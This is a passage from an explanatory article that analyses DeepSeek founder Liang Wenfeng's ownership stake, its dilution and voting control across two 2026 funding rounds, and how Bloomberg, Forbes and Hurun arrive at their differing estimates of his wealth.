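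Liang may have been paying for the capital he had taken in April. Spread over 5 million yuan of registered capital, 20 billion yuan comes to 4,000 yuan for each yuan of capital, less than a fifth of what outsiders paid two months later. That price would value DeepSeek at 60 billion yuan, or about $9 billion. The press reported a valuation of $10 billion in April, which is close, but the two figures differ enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

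He could also have given the company money without taking new shares. Other shareholders would then have received about 18% of the benefit, or 3.7 billion yuan, without paying for it. Or DeepSeek may still owe him shares that it has not registered, though none had appeared by November. Issuing him 20 billion yuan of shares at the price outsiders paid would raise his current stake only to about 68.9%, so either explanation makes little difference to his percentage.

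Liang's 20 billion yuan investment is weak evidence for the first-round valuation, because the registry does not show that he bought shares at the price outside investors paid. If he had paid that price, it would show that he thought it was fair.

The Next Web reports that the $3 billion came from profits at High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, but cites no evidence. High-Flyer is the obvious source, although $3 billion is a lot for a firm with about $8 billion in assets, much of which presumably belongs to clients. A fund manager that keeps a fifth of its clients' gains, a common rate, needs gains of $15 billion to collect $3 billion, before paying its staff and other owners. High-Flyer may have earned that much over a decade, particularly if it also invested its own money. The profits probably date from before 2026, because 凤凰网 reports that eight of nine High-Flyer products were down for the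 year by July. Liang could also have borrowed some of the money.

### A smaller percentage worth more

The second round diluted Liang's stake as follows:

81.65% × 16,447,496 ÷ 19,918,707 = 67.42%

The formula assumes that Liang bought nothing, and its result matches the total in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The match may not be independent confirmation, because that total was itself calculated from the registry. But the registry entries also suggest that he bought nothing, since all of the new capital went to Hangzhou Chengyan and the national AI fund, and his direct 25.6% still corresponds to 5.1 million yuan.

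The value of Liang's stake depends on the price per yuan of registered capital, which rose from about 21,300 yuan in the first round to about 30,400 in the second. At those prices, his 13.43 million yuan of registered capital was worth about 286 billion yuan in June and 408 billion in November. He gained about 122 billion yuan on paper while his ownership share fell by 14 percentage points.

Dilution alone did not reduce the value of Liang's stake. If investors had put in the same 105.5 billion yuan at the first-round price, DeepSeek would have had to issue more shares, and his stake would have fallen further, to about 62.8%. It would still have been worth 286 billion yuan, because the additional 105.5 billion in the company's cash would have offset his smaller percentage. His entire gain came from the higher price, which also limited the dilution.

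Liang's stake will fall again, to about 65%, if DeepSeek issues new shares for all the staff options it set aside in June.

### Why he had so much left

Most founders need outside money before anyone knows whether their company will succeed, so they sell shares when the price is low. 凤凰网 considers a founder lucky to still own 20% of the company when it lists. Tang Jie of Zhipu, one of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, directly owns 7.4% of his company.

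Liang didn't have to make those early sales because he could use High-Flyer's profits. In 2025 DeepSeek spent 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure. If it had raised that sum from investors at a valuation of 7.2 billion yuan, 凤凰网's estimate for that year, they would have received 14% of the company. In the second round, the same sum bought 0.2%. Investors might have accepted a much higher valuation after DeepSeek's sudden fame in January 2025, but even at ten times 凤凰网's estimate they would have received 1.6%, eight times the share it bought in the second round.

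He could take this route only because he already owned a profitable business, High-Flyer, that could fund DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's models had failed, High-Flyer's owners would have borne the losses that venture capitalists usually take.

By the autumn of 2026, outside investors had put in roughly 136 billion yuan and owned just under 25% of DeepSeek.

### Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman

In late November Faisal put Liang's fortune at $55 billion, compared with $25.5 billion for Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and $21.6 billion for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The accompanying title of "richest creator of AI models" covers only people whose companies earn most of their revenue directly from models, which excludes Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the founders of Google.

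| Founder | Estimated fortune | Company's value | Founder's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | $55 billion | $91 billion | 67.4% |
| Brockman | $25.5 billion | $1.25 trillion (target) | about 2% |
| Amodei | $21.6 billion | $1.5 trillion (offer price) | about 1.3% |

*Brockman's stake is his estimated fortune divided by OpenAI's target valuation.*

By these figures, Anthropic is worth about 16 times as much as DeepSeek, but Liang's percentage stake in DeepSeek is about 50 times Amodei's in Anthropic. If Liang owned 1.3% of DeepSeek, his stake would be worth about $1.2 billion.

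Amodei's holding is the best documented of the three. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the company's filing, which put it at 240.6 million shares, or about 1.4% of Anthropic before the listing. Amodei then sold about 3.4 million of those shares, and the company issued new ones. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (CBS News, 2026) valued each founder's holding at about $20 billion at the offer price.

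Published valuations of Anthropic differ. ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026) gave "well above $1.5 trillion" on the first day of trading. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gave around $1.1 trillion a day later, when the shares were at about $85. The fall in the share price explains only part of the gap. The lower figure implies about 13 billion shares, while the valuation at the offer price implies about 18 billion, so the lower figure may leave out options and other rights to future shares. Even at $1.1 trillion, Anthropic is worth 12 times as much as DeepSeek.

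Amodei's stake is so small partly because of outside investors and partly because he shares the founders' portion with six others, who each hold almost as many shares as he does. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the seven stakes are worth roughly $142 billion in total, so a single founder who held them all would be far richer than Liang. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding, and wealth estimates still count the pledged shares.

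The ranking of Amodei and Brockman is less certain than Liang's lead. Amodei's shares were worth about $17.5 billion at their lowest price in the week after the listing and $25.3 billion on November 30, just below Brockman's $25.5 billion. Brockman's figure had not changed since July, which suggests that nobody had revalued his stake since then. The estimate of Liang's fortune also stays fixed between funding rounds.

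### Ownership and control

Founders can control a company with a small economic stake. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own roughly 10% of the shares but have 50.1% of the votes.

Besides his large stake, Liang controls 99.6% of the votes if votes follow registered capital. That total includes his own 25.6%, Cheng'en's 49.7%, and the 24.3% held by the investors' partnerships, where his company is the general partner. The national AI fund has the remaining 0.4%. This assumes that Liang directs Cheng'en's votes, which he must do if, as 凤凰网 reports, he had close to 100% of the votes after the first round.

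For now Liang doesn't need the investors' votes, because his own holding and Cheng'en's add up to 75.3%, enough to pass even decisions that require two-thirds. Another round the size of the second would reduce that to about 62%, and he would then need votes from the investors' partnerships to approve a merger or change the charter.

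## How the $55 billion estimate of Liang's wealth is made

The $55 billion is Bloomberg's estimate, and nearly all of it is Liang's 67.42% stake in DeepSeek. At a valuation of $86 billion, that stake is worth about $58 billion. Bloomberg probably deducted 5% because shares in a private company are hard to sell, though its earlier estimates fit another explanation slightly better.

### Whose estimate it is

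Some reports, such as Коммерсантъ's, credit The Straits Times with the figure, but the newspaper almost certainly got it from Bloomberg. Its July article on Liang's wealth ended with Bloomberg's credit line and put the fortune of OpenAI's Greg Brockman at $25.5 billion. The November reports give the same amount for Brockman, which would be unlikely if the newspaper had started making its own estimates in between.

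### How Bloomberg values a private fortune

Bloomberg's index covers the world's 500 richest people. According to Morin, a consultant who researches potential donors for charities, Bloomberg values a stake in a listed company at the latest closing price. For a private company, it usually applies the price-to-earnings ratio of similar listed companies, or a related ratio based on earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation.

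Neither ratio works for DeepSeek, which is losing money. Bloomberg's July estimate used the $50 billion valuation from the first round instead. If Bloomberg had valued DeepSeek at 23 times annualized revenue, Anthropic's ratio when it listed, the company would have been worth about $23 billion and Liang's stake $15.5 billion.

After valuing a private company, Bloomberg usually subtracts a *liquidity discount* of 5%, because an owner who needed money quickly might have to accept a lower price. It may subtract more for companies in risky countries, using S&P's government credit ratings. Forbes subtracts 10% for liquidity.

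Bloomberg can also make larger adjustments for a particular company. From March 2024, when the US House of Representatives passed legislation aimed at TikTok, it took 25% off its valuation of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In June 2026 it reduced that discount and factored in new valuations from large investors such as BlackRock and Fidelity. According to IBTimes UK's *TikTok Billionaire Zhang Yiming's Net Worth Soars Past Mukesh Ambani's*, the changes added $24 billion to the estimated fortune of ByteDance's founder in a single day. A 25% discount would cut Liang's $58 billion stake to $43.5 billion. DeepSeek's dependence on American chips might justify such a discount, but the published $55 billion estimate is too high to include one.

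Bloomberg makes no assumptions about personal debt, while Forbes subtracts any debts it knows of. Bloomberg also counts cash from dividends and share sales, after deducting tax at the highest rate in the person's country. It does not describe deducting the tax that would be due on unsold shares.

Bloomberg rates its confidence in each profile in the index from one to five stars. One star means the fortune consists mostly of private assets and that Bloomberg had to make several assumptions about them. Liang's fortune is almost entirely private, but the company registry documents his ownership unusually well, so most of the uncertainty is about DeepSeek's value.

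### The missing $3 billion

At a valuation of $86 billion, Liang's 67.42% stake is worth $58.0 billion before any adjustment, $3 billion more than the published estimate. Bloomberg's usual 5% liquidity discount would account for the difference by reducing the figure to $55.1 billion. Because the published figures are rounded, the actual discount could be between about 4% and 6.5%.

His other assets cannot explain the gap, because they would add to the total. Bloomberg has published a value for only one of them, his stake in his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The Standard's *DeepSeek founders are worth US1 billion or US150 billion*, a Bloomberg story from February 2025, put that stake at $71 million, assuming he owned 51%. That is about 0.1% of the current estimate of his wealth.

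Bloomberg's $71 million value for Liang's share of High-Flyer looks low beside the $3 billion he reportedly put into DeepSeek sixteen months later. If that $3 billion came from High-Flyer's profits, he must have had savings more than 40 times as large as the value of his share. Bloomberg's method could easily miss them. Bloomberg values a hedge fund business by comparing the assets it manages with those of listed competitors, and leaves out fee income because the amounts cannot always be verified. It also leaves out a manager's own money if it is mixed with clients' money. Any savings Liang still has would be in addition to the $55 billion.

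Debt is a more plausible explanation for the gap, which is the same size as his $3 billion investment. Bloomberg may have subtracted that amount because he had to get the money from somewhere, perhaps by borrowing. Its earlier estimates can be used to compare this explanation with the 5% discount.

| Bloomberg's estimate | Stake × valuation | Less 5% | Less $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026: $36 billion | 78% × $50 billion = $39.0 billion | $37.1 billion | $36.0 billion |
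| Just before the November change: about $38 billion | 81.65% × $50 billion = $40.8 billion | $38.8 billion | $37.8 billion |
| November 2026: $55 billion | 67.42% × $86 billion = $58.0 billion | $55.1 billion | $55.0 billion |

*The second estimate is calculated from Faisal's report that the fortune rose 45% to $55 billion. The 81.65% in that row assumes that Bloomberg had by then switched to the stake shown in the registry.*

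Subtracting $3 billion reproduces all three estimates, while a 5% discount gives results about $1 billion too high for the first two. The values Faisal gives for two other billionaires' stakes also show no discount. Robin Zeng's 0.18% of DeepSeek would be worth at most $151 million after a 5% discount, even allowing for rounding, but the article values it at $154.6 million. The article's value of $70.6 million for the 0.08% held by Zhong Shanshan, founder of the drinks company Nongfu Spring, is also too high to include a 5% discount.

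This evidence is weaker than it looks. If Bloomberg's valuation for the first round was $49 billion, which a newspaper could easily round to $50 billion, the 5% discount fits all three estimates too. An article can also give the value of a stake before any discount, even if the index applies one.

The discount is the safer explanation because Bloomberg has a stated rule for it. Deducting Liang's investment would require an assumption about personal debt, which Bloomberg says it does not make. The two explanations give figures only about $100 million apart in November, but the figures would diverge if DeepSeek's valuation changed a lot, because the discount is a percentage of the valuation while the deduction is a fixed sum.

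One argument against any discount is that the second-round price probably already reflects the restrictions on investors, so taking off another 5% for the difficulty of selling may count the same disadvantage twice.

### How much the valuation matters

Every $1 billion added to DeepSeek's valuation adds $674 million to the value of Liang's stake. The choice of published valuation can therefore change the estimate of his fortune by up to $4 billion, more than the 5% discount does.

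| DeepSeek's valuation | Liang's stake | Less 5% | Less 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $86 billion | $58.0 billion | $55.1 billion | $52.2 billion |
| 605.5 billion yuan ($90.4 billion) | $60.9 billion | $57.9 billion | $54.8 billion |
| 607.8 billion yuan ($90.7 billion) | $61.2 billion | $58.1 billion | $55.0 billion |
| 615.5 billion yuan ($91.9 billion) | $61.9 billion | $58.8 billion | $55.7 billion |

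*Converted at 6.70 yuan to the dollar, the rate on November 24.*

The 605.5 billion yuan valuation calculated from the registry would put Liang's fortune at about $58 billion under Bloomberg's usual rules, almost $3 billion above the published estimate.

A 10% discount on any of the three yuan valuations also gives roughly $55 billion, so the total alone cannot show which valuation Bloomberg started from. But the November reports give $86 billion and $55 billion together, and the 10% discount is Forbes's, not Bloomberg's.

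The published valuations all assume that investors paid a fair price. If DeepSeek listed and its shares settled 30% below the second-round price, Liang's stake would be worth about $43 billion. Bloomberg would then use the market price, with no liquidity discount.

### Bloomberg's estimates since 2025

In February 2025, Bloomberg published estimates of DeepSeek's value from seven start-up founders and AI experts, ranging from $1 billion to more than $150 billion. The Standard's headline applied this range to DeepSeek's founders instead of the company. With the 84% stake that Bloomberg assumed, Liang's share would have been worth from $840 million to more than $126 billion.

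The highest estimate came from the founder of a Canadian telecoms company, who thought DeepSeek was worth half as much as OpenAI. The lowest came from a venture capitalist in Boston, who compared DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic and valued it at at least $1 billion. The experts' middle estimates ranged from $2 billion to $30 billion. Jeffrey Emanuel, who runs a blockchain company, told Bloomberg it was "basically impossible to give a convincing answer" about a secretive firm that its founder financed himself.

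Bloomberg later settled on an estimate of $16.7 billion for Liang's wealth, which implies that DeepSeek was worth about $20 billion. That was twice the valuation the press reported in April 2026, and no share sale had yet shown which valuation was more accurate.

The first round set a price for DeepSeek's shares, and on July 13 Bloomberg raised its estimate of Liang's wealth to $36 billion. According to The Next Web, that added about $19 billion overnight, nearly four weeks after investors had paid for their shares. The estimate seems to have risen by another $2 billion between July and November, to about $38 billion. Correcting his stake from 78% to 81.65% would explain this, as the extra 3.65% was worth about $1.8 billion at a valuation of $50 billion.

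In the last step, the estimate rose from about $38 billion to $55 billion, based on a much higher valuation and a smaller stake. According to Faisal, the estimate has more than tripled since the start of 2026, which suggests that it began the year at or near $16.7 billion. Part of that increase reflects the higher price of DeepSeek's shares in the second round, but more than half came in July, when Bloomberg replaced its own guess with a price that investors had paid.

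### Why Forbes and Hurun give other figures

Forbes, the American business magazine, and Hurun, a research firm that publishes lists of rich people in China, also estimate Liang's wealth. Both published their latest known figures before the second round appeared in the registry.

| Date | Publisher | Liang's fortune | Value of DeepSeek behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Forbes | $1 billion | Not reported |
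| Late 2025 | Forbes | $11.5 billion | $15 billion |
| July 13, 2026 | Bloomberg | $36 billion | $50 billion |
| July 27, 2026 | Forbes | $39.5 billion | $52 to $54 billion (calculated) |
| October 27, 2026 | Hurun | 280 billion yuan ($42 billion) | 343 billion yuan ($51 billion, calculated) |
| November 24, 2026 | Bloomberg | $55 billion | $86 billion |

*AI boom creates wealth at record pace* (Ngo, 2026) gives Forbes's estimate of Liang's fortune as $11.5 billion. According to a Forbes text reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, analysts and investors told the magazine that DeepSeek might be worth 5% to 10% of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation, and Forbes used the bottom of that range, $15 billion. Liang's 84.3% stake, after Forbes's usual 10% discount, would then be worth $11.4 billion. His other assets could easily account for the difference.

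BestBrokers, a financial research firm, made Forbes's figures for July 2025 and July 2026 widely known by comparing them and finding that Liang's wealth had grown 3,850%, faster than any other billionaire's. IT之家 reports that the firm took the older figure from an archived copy of Forbes's live ranking. The growth rate is due more to the low starting figure than to changes at DeepSeek. Forbes raised its estimate from $1 billion to $11.5 billion within months, while the company still had no outside shareholders. Measured from $11.5 billion, the increase to July 2026 is about 240%.

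凤凰网 attributes the gap between Forbes's $39.5 billion estimate and Bloomberg's $36 billion to different assumptions about Liang's stake and the liquidity discount. The stake probably explains part of the gap, because Bloomberg was still using 78%. But Forbes normally applies a larger discount than Bloomberg, which should have made its estimate lower, all else being equal.

Forbes must therefore have used a higher valuation, a larger stake, or both. If it applied its 10% discount, it valued the stake at $43.9 billion before the discount. That implies a company valuation of about $54 billion if Forbes used the registry's 81.65% stake, or $52 billion if it used the 84.3% that Liang owned before April. The $52 billion figure matches the first-round valuation in Anhui Korrun's stock-exchange filing. Forbes may have combined the new price with an out-of-date stake, but it has not published the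 calculation.

钛媒体's *梁文锋财富飙升至近400亿美元，跻身全球富豪榜前50名* (2026) links the $39.5 billion to a valuation of about 400 billion yuan. That valuation is too high to be the one Forbes used, because it would have made an 81.65% stake worth $48 billion, or $43.5 billion after a 10% discount.

东方财富网's *AI加速创富 梁文锋首次上榜！* (2026) reports that Liang entered Hurun's list in October with 280 billion yuan, and DoNews reports that he ranked seventh. An 81.65% stake was worth about 286 billion yuan at the first-round price, so Hurun appears to have used that price with little or no discount. Hurun published its list three days before The Information reported the final size of the round.

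Liang had never appeared on the list before, although anyone with 5 billion yuan qualifies. In 2025, Hurun must have either put his wealth below that amount or decided not to estimate it. Late that year, Forbes estimated his wealth at the equivalent of roughly 80 billion yuan.

By comparison, the estimates made after the first round are close together. Bloomberg, Forbes and Hurun put Liang's wealth at $36 billion, $39.5 billion and about $42 billion, all based on roughly the same share price. Their estimates for the owner of a private company can differ much more. Bloomberg put the wealth of ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, at $92.8 billion in early June, while Forbes put it at $69.3 billion in late July.

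### What Liang could turn into cash

Liang could not spend close to $55 billion. His DeepSeek shares pay him nothing unless the company distributes money to its owners, which is unlikely while it is losing money and buying chips. About $10 billion of the estimate is his share of the cash that investors put in during the second round, which DeepSeek holds in its accounts. He could not take his part as a dividend without the other owners receiving theirs.

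To get cash, Liang would have to sell shares or borrow against them. At the second-round price, his stake is worth about 408 billion yuan, three times the roughly 136 billion yuan that outside investors have put into DeepSeek across both rounds. Those investors also bought shares to fund DeepSeek's computing power, which buying Liang's own shares would not do.

Even a partial sale could reduce his wealth on paper by more than the cash it raised. If he sold a tenth of his stake and the price fell by 10%, he would receive about 37 billion yuan before tax, and his remaining shares would be worth 331 billion. His total wealth, including the cash, would fall from 408 billion to about 367 billion yuan, a loss of 41 billion.

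Selling voting shares would also weaken Liang's control. He and Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership through which he holds most of his stake, could sell 8.6% of the company, worth about 52 billion yuan or $7.8 billion, before their combined votes fell below the two-thirds needed for major decisions. If they sold more, Liang would depend on the votes of the investors' partnerships, and those votes will pass to other people if the partnerships sell their shares after a listing.

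Liang could keep the votes by selling interests in a partnership that his own company runs, as DeepSeek did in both rounds. But most of his stake is already in Ningbo Cheng'en, which has other owners and whose agreement may restrict what he can sell.

Borrowing against his shares would let Liang raise money without selling any. A lender would probably offer only a fraction of their value, since it might have to sell them if he failed to repay. Bloomberg excludes shares in a listed company that their owner has pledged as collateral. If Liang took out such a loan after a listing, Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth could therefore fall by more than the amount he borrowed, which could lower his ranking.
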